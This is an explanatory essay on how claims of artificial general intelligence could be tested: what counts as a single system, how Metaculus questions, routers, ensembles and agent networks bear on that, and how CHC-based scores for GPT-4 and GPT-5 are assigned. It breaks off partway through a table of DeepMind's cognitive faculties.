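# Testing AI for general intelligence: single systems, cognitive range and architectural stability

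## What has to be specified before generality can be tested?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of what people do with their minds. It contrasts with narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and some computer scientists think it already exists. Yet *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from the observation that nobody has a clear framework for measuring progress towards it.

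Claims that a system is generally intelligent usually rest on three requirements. It must be a single system rather than a collection of separate programs, it must cover a broad range of cognitive abilities, and it must have architectural stability, meaning that nobody retrains, rebuilds or reconfigures it between the tasks it is scored on. This is a working definition of architectural stability, because the literature has no settled one. More has been written about the other two requirements, but they are still too loosely defined to test.

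### From a concept to a score

Operationalisation means turning a vague concept into a procedure that yields a measurement or a yes-or-no verdict. In a driving test, for example, the idea of a safe driver is too vague for an examiner to mark, so the licensing authority narrows it to something like "handles ordinary traffic without endangering anyone", sends the candidate round a route, and counts faults against a limit.

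Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A driving test has a fair amount of it, since a candidate who cannot steer will fail, but it has less if the route never includes a motorway or a dark road. If a driving school drills its pupils on the route, a pass may show little more than memory of that route.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a framework by Wallach and colleagues that separates the stages of this process. The loose idea of a safe driver is the background concept, and the authority's narrower wording is the systematised concept. The route and the fault sheet are the measurement instrument, and the number of faults is the measurement. Wallach and colleagues argue that designers have to systematise the concept first, because otherwise they have nothing definite to check the instrument against.

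AI researchers mostly measure systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break down GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, into a concept, a task and a score. The concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Users want to know something broader. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they care whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance. A benchmark can miss a specific part of that ability. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score on it does not predict how a system will handle large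 numbers.

Such gaps are common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models (models trained on large amounts of text) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 32% compared their results with a human baseline. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture. General intelligence is a harder case than most of what these benchmarks measure, because the concept is both contested and made up of many parts.

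### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" while writing about future arms races. He meant machines that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or have any competence the job did not require. His standard was whether they could replace humans at work, such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which appear in Gubrud's draft, and the omission makes it seem much broader.

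Shane Legg arrived at the same phrase a few years later without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled that he found this title too edgy and emailed friends for a better one. He thought Legg's suggestion lacked "pizazz", but it was the best he got. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives "2002 or so".

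The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, differs from Gubrud's in ways that matter for a test. It describes systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. It does not mention human performance, and it includes learning after creation, which Gubrud did not spell out.

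Goertzel calls the word "general" problematic because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He keeps the word because systems can still differ in generality, which he distinguishes from degree of intelligence. Generality here means the range of tasks or abilities a system covers, not how well it does on any one of them.

Later definitions changed the standard again. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The article also reports that Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence in machines or in people. She argues that different problems need different abilities and that some of these conflict, as in young children,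 who learn fast but plan badly. This is a serious objection to the idea of a single underlying quantity that a test could measure. Testers can still count how many kinds of task a system can handle, provided that they first specify which kinds count.

### The parts of a system and of a test

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many people live in a small town. The chatbot is built around a model, which is a trained neural network. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The harness is the software that runs the model through the task. It passes the question in and the answer out, keeps notes and manages what is in the model's input. The model may answer directly, or it may call a tool, which is an outside resource such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter. The software may also fetch documents about the town and place them in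 the model's input before it answers, which is called retrieval. The question, any documents and the conversation so far must all fit into the context window, the amount of text or other input that the model can take into account at one time.

The system is one or more models and everything that runs with them. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and policy documents and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", with the line between the two often unclear. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Engineers also use terms inconsistently. The AI developer Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms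 Worth Getting Right* separates them. Anthropic states that evaluating an agent, a system that carries out tasks in steps with tools, means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

Three more terms describe the test itself. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. A held-out test consists of items that the testers keep private so that developers cannot train systems on them. Contamination occurs when the training data include the test questions, which raises the score without making the system more capable.

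### Six choices that the claim leaves open

Nobody can test the claim that a single system matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks without first making at least six choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI similarly but more strictly, requiring the system to equal or surpass human performance on "all or almost all" cognitive tasks.

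1. What is inside the system. The tester may score the model with the thinnest possible harness, or the whole product with its search engine and code interpreter. Burnell and colleagues favour the whole system. They concede that its measured intelligence then depends on the harness, much as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator.

2. Which tasks. Bengio and colleagues define cognitive tasks as distinct from physical ones, with writing and programming among their examples. According to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Scientific American interviewed, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was plain that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. The tester also has to decide whether the tasks should be familiar ones or, as in the ARC-AGI puzzles, deliberately new.

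3. How to group them. A thousand test items need headings before anyone can say that a system covers a broad range. Burnell and colleagues use ten cognitive faculties, and other researchers start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from test scores. A weakness that has its own heading is easy to see, and one that shares a heading with a strength is not.

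4. How to combine the results. An average lets a high score in one ability pay for a low score in another. A rule that every ability must reach the bar allows no such trade. A third option is to publish a cognitive profile, which lists the scores ability by ability, and to give no total.

5. Which humans. The bar could be the median adult, the median graduate or the best specialist in each field. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the AI system. Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI scheme ranked systems against human skill, but as Scientific American noted, it gave no way to establish the human comparison.

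6. What may change between tasks. Engineers can retrain a model before each test, swap its tools or write it new instructions. A ban on every kind of change would go too far, because a system that learns from experience changes too, and the wording in Goertzel and Pennachin's book makes such learning part of the definition. Burnell and colleagues also want systems to acquire and retain new skills over time. A workable rule therefore has to separate the changes that people make to a system from those that come about through its own learning.

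### One system, opposite verdicts

An invented system shows how much test results depend on these choices. Marten is a language model with a search engine, a code interpreter and a file for notes. The table gives the percentage of test items Marten answers correctly, with and without those tools, beside the medians for two groups of people. All the numbers are made up.

| Ability | Marten with tools | Marten without tools | Median adult | Median graduate |
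|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 92 | 92 | 75 | 85 |
| Mathematics | 96 | 81 | 55 | 80 |
| Factual knowledge | 95 | 78 | 50 | 70 |
| Visual reasoning | 64 | 64 | 70 | 78 |
| Long-term memory | 70 | 20 | 65 | 68 |
| Average | 83.4 | 67.0 | 63.0 | 76.2 |

Two teams can use defensible methods to test the claim that Marten matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks and still reach opposite conclusions. The first team tests Marten as customers use it, with tools, and averages the five scores. Marten gets 83.4 against 63.0 for ordinary adults, so the team reports that the claim is true. The second team wants to know what the model can do unaided, and takes "across a broad range" to mean that there are no gaps. It removes the tools and requires every ability to reach the adult median. Marten falls short on visual reasoning (64 against 70) and far short on memory (20 against 65), so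 the team reports that the claim is false.

The rule for combining scores explains more of the disagreement than the tools do. Without tools, Marten's average is still 67.0, above the adult figure. Removing them changes the first team's verdict only if that team compares Marten with graduates, in which case Marten passes with tools, at 83.4, and fails without them. If the second team allows tools but keeps its strict rule, Marten still fails, on visual reasoning alone.

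The team could easily remove that failure without improving Marten. A text-only test would leave out visual reasoning, and Marten would pass on the four remaining abilities. Or the team could keep every item and group mathematics and visual reasoning under one heading, "reasoning". Marten's average there is 80 and the adults' is 62.5, so Marten would pass in all four categories under the strict rule.

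Suppose, finally, that Marten scored 70 on memory because engineers switched on a special note-taking set-up for those tasks alone, and that it scores 58 with its ordinary set-up. Its pass in four categories stands if the rules allow reconfiguration between tasks. If they forbid it, Marten's memory score falls below the adult median of 65 and it fails again, even though its weights haven't changed.

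## What counts as a single system?

Marten, the invented AI from the scoring example, might not be a single system. Its makers could have written five separate programs, one for each ability in the table, and put them behind one chat window. The scores would be the same. Anyone who requires a single system therefore has to say how its parts must be joined and how a tester could check this.

### The Metaculus questions

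Forecasters made a well-known attempt to write such a rule in two questions about general AI on Metaculus, a website where people put dates and probabilities on future events. A user called Anthony opened the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The stronger one, which drops the word "weakly", uses revised, harder criteria written by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. Both define an AI system as a "single unified software system" that meets four conditions.

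| Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average 90% on a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with the first answer given |
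| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot body |

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The test is adversarial when skilled judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, and the Winograd challenge consists of sentences in which readers need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The two questions also use different human standards. A typical college-educated person should find all the weak tasks easy, while the strong tasks need only be possible for some people.

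The wording of the strong question has changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, uses an older version that requires a 90% average on the Hendrycks dataset and at least 75% in every subject. The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved in March 2026 requires only the average, so one weak subject no longer rules a system out.

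Both questions also define a "unified" system as one integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on one of the written tasks, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car. According to a note in brackets, this requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one kind of task, and is not really an extra test of introspection.

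Neither question had resolved in a copy of the Metaculus list from after mid-May 2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weak question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the strong one, from about 1,900. These medians change considerably. In late October 2025 they were 17 October 2027 and June 2033, and in March 2026 they were 11 April 2028 and August 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. Much of the spread among forecasters must come from different views of how fast AI is improving. Some may come from different readings of the criteria, since nobody knows how strictly Metaculus would apply the word "unified".

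### Where the clause gives way

A judge can watch a system explain itself or report its progress, but cannot see from a chat window whether somebody cobbled it together. A cobbled-together system can also easily produce such explanations and reports. Suppose one program plays Montezuma's Revenge and writes a log of its moves, and a separate chatbot reads the log. When a judge asks how the game is going, the chatbot gives a fluent and accurate report. The pair shows the behavior given in the clause as a sign of unity, even though it is the kind of assembly the clause is meant to exclude.

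The opposite problem is a system that is unified but narrow. A company could train one network on the four listed tasks and nothing else. The weak question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but it permits training on other mathematics problems and doesn't prohibit building a system for the test. The software researcher Andy Matuschak, who thinks GPT-4 already counts as a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", was fairly confident that a version fine-tuned (trained further) for the test could pass every part except the Atari game.

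Defenders of the questions reply that the four tasks differ so much that any system able to do all four will be general in practice. This is plausible for the conversation test, because a good judge can bring up any subject and a broadly trained language model is the easiest way to cope. It is less convincing for the other three tasks, which a developer can study in advance. The defence rests on a guess about how companies will build their systems, and the criteria don't require them to build that way.

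People also overlook the unity requirement when they tally results. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that lists three of the four weak conditions as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. The summary is second-hand, and it warns that independent confirmation of the three results varies. Even if all three are sound, three different models achieved them. One later model may well be able to do everything on the list, but showing this would require testing that model on all of it.

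The component tests have also become dated. The Loebner contest has ended, so a judge would have to decide what would have won it. The limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data is hard to verify for a model trained on much of the web, especially when its developer keeps that data private. In the strong question, the link to the instructions for the model Ferrari, a kit from around 2021, now leads to an archived copy. Each of these problems leaves more of the verdict to the judge's discretion, though none directly affects the idea of a unified system.

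The strong question's rules explicitly allow for discretion. According to the text on Manifold, it can resolve in any of three ways: a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. The developers' statement matters most for deciding what counts as a single system, because a company may use "unified" quite differently from the people who wrote the clause.

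Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a problem with the strong question that unity alone would not fix, which is that a rigid model could meet all four conditions without being able to create new capabilities for itself. The market put a 76% chance on its author declining to call the winning system AGI, but very little money was bet, so the figure is only weak evidence of what forecasters think. The worry is reasonable, since a unified system that passes four tests may still be unable to learn a fifth task.

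### How a tester could look for the joins

A better rule would replace "cobbled together" with something testers can measure, such as shared weights, shared memory, transfer between tasks, or the effect of removing a part.

Shared weights are the simplest to check, at least for a tester with access to the files, who can confirm that the same file of weights produced every answer. But one file can hold several separate networks. For example, a developer could save four narrow networks with weights θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ together as θ = (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, θ₄), then add a switch that recognises the type of task and activates the matching quarter. The result is a single network with a single set of weights, but no weight in θ contributes to more than one type of task. Confirming that every answer came from one file therefore doesn't show whether different tasks use the same weights, which is what matters.

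To test for shared memory, the tester gives the system information during one task and checks whether the system can use it in another. A user might tell Marten in conversation that a colleague has moved to Lisbon, and later ask it to read a photographed staff list and mark any outdated addresses. If the part that reads images never receives what the user said, Marten will fail to mark the colleague's old address.

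Transfer goes further, because it concerns what a system can do with what it has learned. If A and B are two tasks, a tester can write

T(A→B) = score on B after learning A − score on B before learning A.

In a bundle of unconnected programs, T is zero for every pair of tasks, because work on A changes nothing that B uses. In a connected system, T should be positive for some pairs. For instance, the tester could invent a card game, explain its rules in writing, and then show a photograph of a hand and ask which cards the player may legally put down. This test needs no access to the system's internals, which is a large advantage with commercial products. The game has to be new, because the system may otherwise have learned to play it from pictures during training.

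The removal test requires access to the system's parts, because the tester disables them one at a time and records how many points each ability loses. The invented figures below compare a version of Marten made of three separate programs with a version whose three parts work together. Both versions start from the scores Marten had with its tools.

| Version and part removed | Language (92) | Mathematics (96) | Visual reasoning (64) |
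|---|---|---|---|
| Separate programs: language | −92 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate programs: mathematics | 0 | −96 | 0 |
| Separate programs: vision | 0 | 0 | −64 |
| Joined parts: A | −31 | −38 | −12 |
| Joined parts: B | −22 | −27 | −19 |
| Joined parts: C | −9 | −14 | −41 |

Removing a separate program eliminates one ability and leaves the rest intact, whereas removing a joined part affects several abilities, though part C clearly matters most for vision. Real results would be harder to interpret. A large network may have enough spare capacity that removing a part has little effect, and an engineer may be unable to tell where one part ends and the next begins. A table for people would also be lopsided, since a stroke in a small area of the brain can take away much of a person's speech and leave other abilities largely intact. The removal test therefore measures a degree of integration, and a yes-or-no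 verdict requires choosing a threshold.

### From one set of weights to a network of agents

The strictest reading of "single system" requires one set of weights for everything. A plain language model with no other parts satisfies it. So, despite the name, does a mixture of experts, a kind of network in which some layers contain several smaller networks called experts. For each fragment of text x, a small gating network chooses a few experts and weights their outputs, so that the layer produces

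y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x),

where Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is zero for every expert that the gate leaves out.

A mixture-of-experts model generally counts as a single system. Engineers usually train the gate and the experts together, without assigning any expert a subject, and the gate may send two fragments of the same word to different experts. The experts' outputs then pass through shared layers. Such a model could in principle become a bundle of separate specialists if training happened to send all the chemistry to one expert and all the poetry to another. Removing the experts one by one and retesting the model would reveal this.

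A router between models is a looser arrangement. It chooses a model once per query, from outside the models, and each model has its own weights. GPT-5 is the well-known case. OpenAI's launch post describes it under the heading "One unified system", and Metaculus also uses the word "unified". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a fast model that answers most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder problems, and a router that quickly picks one of them. The router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI planned to integrate these capabilities into a single model in the near future.

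Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Routing between models also affects test results. Researchers who scored GPT-5 against Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory ran it in "Auto" mode, which lets the router choose the model. The score therefore belongs to the router and its models together, and a reader cannot tell which model earned which points. When users reach their usage limit, OpenAI sends their remaining queries to a mini version of each model, so a tester working through a long list of items in the chat product could finish the test on weaker models than the ones that began it. OpenAI also kept training the router on users' behaviour and on measured correctness, which raises the separate question of whether the system stays the same from one task to the next.

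Still, the router in GPT-5, as OpenAI described it, divides the work mostly by difficulty, and both main models take questions on any subject, so GPT-5 is not a bundle of narrow programs. If a tester removed the reasoning model, GPT-5 would do worse on hard problems in every field but would still cover every field. A system that sent legal questions to a legal model and chess to a chess program would lose a whole subject with each removal. The removal test can therefore give very different results for two products with the same diagram of a router connected to several models.

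Separate models can still fail to act as one. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models, whose answers subtly contradicted each other, but he could not confirm this. Testers could check for such contradictions by asking the same question in an easy form and a difficult form and comparing the answers. The possibility also weakens the Metaculus clause a little further. If the fast model answered a question and the reasoning model handled the follow-up "why?", the explanation would come from a model that did not do the reasoning behind the answer, however convincing it sounded.

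An ensemble is different again, because all its models answer the same question and a rule such as a majority vote combines the answers. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

so the vote gains about eight points. Now suppose that the three are specialists, each right 90% of the time in its own subject and 20% elsewhere. On any question one of them knows the subject and two do not, and the chance that at least two are right is only 0.328. A router that always found the right specialist would score 90%. Voting therefore works as a rough test of what an ensemble contains. If a plain vote does well across many subjects, most of its members must be broadly capable. An ensemble of that kind raises the score and adds little to the range, since a vote cannot often rescue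 a task that nearly every member fails.

A group of coordinated agents is the loosest arrangement that might count as a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how four agents might produce a financial report in five steps. Agent A takes the request and assigns the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then summarises the results. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could have produced alone.

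The Metaculus clause doesn't clearly settle whether this team counts as a single system. Agent A can explain the reasoning and report progress at every stage, but somebody assembled the team from specialists. It would be more informative to test whether what one agent learns transfers to another. A tester could tell agent C that a company books its revenue in an unusual way, then check whether agent D allows for this in the next report. The team may pass if all four agents write to and read from a shared store of notes, but if each starts afresh with every request, the team is much closer to a bundle of separate systems with a good manager.

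The members of a team of four are known, but Tomašev and colleagues also consider open networks, in which agents find one another through shared communication protocols, delegate tasks and perhaps buy skills in a market. Before testing such a network, the tester has to decide which agents belong to the system, and the answer may change from one request to the next. If the network can use outside tools, the tester must also decide whether those are part of the system.

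### Does general intelligence have to be one system?

A general system can have specialised parts, and the human brain is the obvious example. Burnell and colleagues point out that the brain has distinct systems and modules with different but interconnected functions. They add two practical reasons for testing an AI system as a whole: developers often do not disclose how a new system works inside, and its components may be hard to separate. A rule that required a single undivided mechanism would be difficult to apply to AI and might exclude people. But because the brain's parts are interconnected, its example does not support calling an unconnected collection of specialised parts general.

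Engineering practice is another reason to be wary of a strict rule. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that linking models lets developers upgrade one piece at a time without paying to retrain a giant model. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of TensorOpera, another AI company, expected development to "spiral" between routing specialised models together and consolidating them into one. If he is right, a tester who required one set of weights would pass a product one year and fail its successor the next, even though users might notice no difference. William Falcon of Lightning AI doubted that anything close to AGI would be "literally one set of weights", and did not mind if it turned out to be a collection of models.

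*Reframing Superintelligence* (K. Eric Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for generality without a single general agent. Drexler describes AI systems as providing services, such as translation, image recognition and internet search, and some services as combining and coordinating more specialised ones. If developers keep adding services, the collection could come to cover practically every task. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference (2018), he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". He avoided the term AGI because it makes people think of an agent, and he sees agents as only one kind of product among many.

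Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the same idea "patchwork AGI", meaning general intelligence that first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Their argument is partly economic. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and specialised agents multiply. The software around an agent also encourages specialisation, because a set-up that makes the agent better in one field can make it worse in others. Agents with complementary strengths then gain from handing work to one another. Patchwork AGI could emerge gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly if somebody introduces a much better program for distributing tasks.

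The usual reply is that a bundle covers only the tasks its builders foresaw. Combining a program that translates with one that plays chess does not produce one that can learn bridge. The number of uncovered tasks grows quickly once tasks require several skills together. Ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and connecting the pairs that customers ask for leaves the rest unconnected. A person who can read a map and speak some Portuguese can give directions in Lisbon even if nobody taught them to combine those skills. On this view, unity matters because it makes success on tested tasks better evidence about untested ones, so dropping the requirement removes part of the reason for calling the system general.

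In Drexler's model, one service develops new services, so the bundle is not limited to what its builders foresaw. When no existing service can meet a request, other services interpret it, suggest ways to implement it, ask for clarification, and build and test something new. But this generality comes mainly from the development service, and a tester who examined the translation service, the chess service and the others one by one would miss it. The test therefore has to include requests that nothing in the collection can yet handle.

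Whether the answer works also depends on who develops the missing service and how long it takes. Drexler wrote in 2019 that basic innovations in AI, and the choice of where automated methods should search for improvements, would depend on human insight for some time. To the extent that people still supply the missing service, the test is partly measuring their intelligence. People also need weeks or years to acquire a skill, so a delay does not disqualify a system, but without a time limit almost any software company would eventually pass. A tester could, for example, allow a week and no human help.

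The criterion Tomašev and colleagues propose for networks of agents is that the network should routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to reach a threshold for general intelligence. This excludes a network made up of one very capable agent and many idle ones. The financial report example would meet the criterion in one domain. They leave the threshold open, so a tester still has to decide how many domains are enough and how to divide them up. The criterion also doesn't distinguish a network that found its own way of combining skills from one whose designers specified every combination in advance.

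Tomašev and colleagues also allow people in the patchwork. They would still call it patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives, coordinated the work and hired human experts only for narrow jobs or physical tasks. They concede that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, because a group with enough capable people can already do whatever people can do. They guard against this by limiting the human role, which a tester could examine with the removal method by taking the people out and seeing which tasks fail.

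There may also be no clear moment when a patchwork becomes a general system. Standard tests examine a single system, which an open network of agents does not provide. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a general system could emerge without anyone recognising it at once, while developers were still testing each agent separately and finding nothing general in any of them. They suggest continuously monitoring the most complex tasks that the best coalitions of agents can complete, the rate at which new collaborations produce new capabilities, and the appearance of stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information.

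## Which abilities make up a broad cognitive range?

After deciding what belongs to the system, whether one network or a patchwork of agents, a tester needs to decide what the system should be able to do. Marten's table listed only five abilities to keep the example short. Two research groups have drawn up much fuller lists, each with ten headings.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. The paper bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, because people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

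### How psychologists mapped human abilities

CHC theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It developed from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together.

Suppose a thousand people take four tests, in vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. (In the last two, they have to picture how a shape would look once turned or folded.) People who do well in vocabulary tend to do well in general knowledge, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Mental rotation and paper folding also correlate at 0.64. Across the pairs, for instance between vocabulary and paper folding, the correlation is only 0.32. A statistician can explain this pattern by assuming that each pair depends on one hidden ability, or factor:

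score = λ × F + e,

where F is a person's level on the factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and e is everything peculiar to that test. With scores and factors on a standard scale, two tests of the same factor correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which matches the data. The weaker link across the pairs implies that the two factors themselves correlate at 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

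Psychologists have used large collections of tests to map cognitive abilities at several levels. Narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning, are at the bottom. Groups of them form broad abilities, such as visual processing or fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so many psychologists put a general factor above them.

Factor analysis depends entirely on differences between people. Nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists after somebody shuts it in a cupboard. A test of this would give everyone the same score, so the method could not detect the ability, however much people rely on it. AI systems also may not show the same groupings of abilities. In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI, so they give reasoning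 no more weight than any other ability.

### Ten domains and a total

Hendrycks and colleagues make each of the ten domains in the CHC-based list worth 10% of a total they call the AGI Score. A system that reached 100% would count as AGI. They scored two OpenAI systems, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). These are the results as published in October 2025, with each domain scored out of ten points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
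|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adapting to a changed rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
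| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new associations, stories and exact wording | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding false statements | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

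GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where systems benefit most from large amounts of training data. It earned only 28 of the 70 points for other abilities. At least 12 of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested could not do. Neither system scored any points for storing long-term memories, which involves tasks such as summarising the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

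In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two totals, so the table covers systems from 2023 and 2025 and is a poor guide to newer ones.

### How an ability becomes a mark

Each domain divides into narrower abilities, and each of these into tasks worth a few points. Induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, carries 4 of the 10 points for reasoning. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which one piece is missing from a grid of patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues have two private sets, which they present both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. They average the system's percentile on the two sets, compared with a human population, and convert it into points:

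- below the 50th percentile, 0 points
- from the 50th up to the 90th, 1 point
- at the 90th or above, 2 points

A system can earn up to 2 points each for pictures and descriptions, and GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4. The scoring is coarse, so a system could improve from the 51st percentile to the 89th without gaining a point, then gain one by reaching the 90th.

Other tasks rely on existing exams. The science task, worth up to 2 points, uses Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. A system earns 1 point for the top mark of 5 in one of physics, chemistry or biology, and 2 points for a 5 in two of them. A third subject earns no more points, because the task tests whether the system knows an appreciable amount of science, and few educated adults know all of it.

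Some tasks take a long time to administer. To earn one point for working memory, the system has to watch films up to three hours long and answer basic questions about them, including some that the films don't answer. For example, after *Star Wars*, the tester may ask what Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count was according to Ben Kenobi. The correct reply is that the film doesn't discuss it.

Published benchmarks also serve as thresholds, which can be either sufficient or only necessary for earning points. In arithmetic, scoring more than 95% on GSM8K is enough for both points, provided that the system has not memorised the answers and still succeeds when the tester varies the questions. In theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, a system must score at human level on two benchmarks, but a grader can still withhold the points if the system fails in other situations.

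Hendrycks and colleagues therefore specify tasks and leave the choice of test items partly open. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition more durable than a fixed dataset, which developers can train on and which usually covers only part of the ability, but it also makes scores harder to compare. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are less precise than others and that different people could arrive at different AGI Scores. Two graders will probably agree on whether a system passed 95% in arithmetic but may well disagree on whether its voice sounds natural. The published totals come without a margin of error, so it is hard to know how much a difference of, say, three points means.

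### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Five months later, Burnell and colleagues thought that existing proposals, including the CHC-based one, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They built their own list of abilities from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, using evidence from experiments, brain imaging, patient studies and computational models. This wider evidence lets them include abilities that hardly vary between healthy adults, such as object permanence, the knowledge that hidden objects still exist.

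| Faculty | What it means | One ability within it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the environment | Separating speakers who talk at the same time |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Controlling a body or a robot |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring irrelevant sights and sounds |
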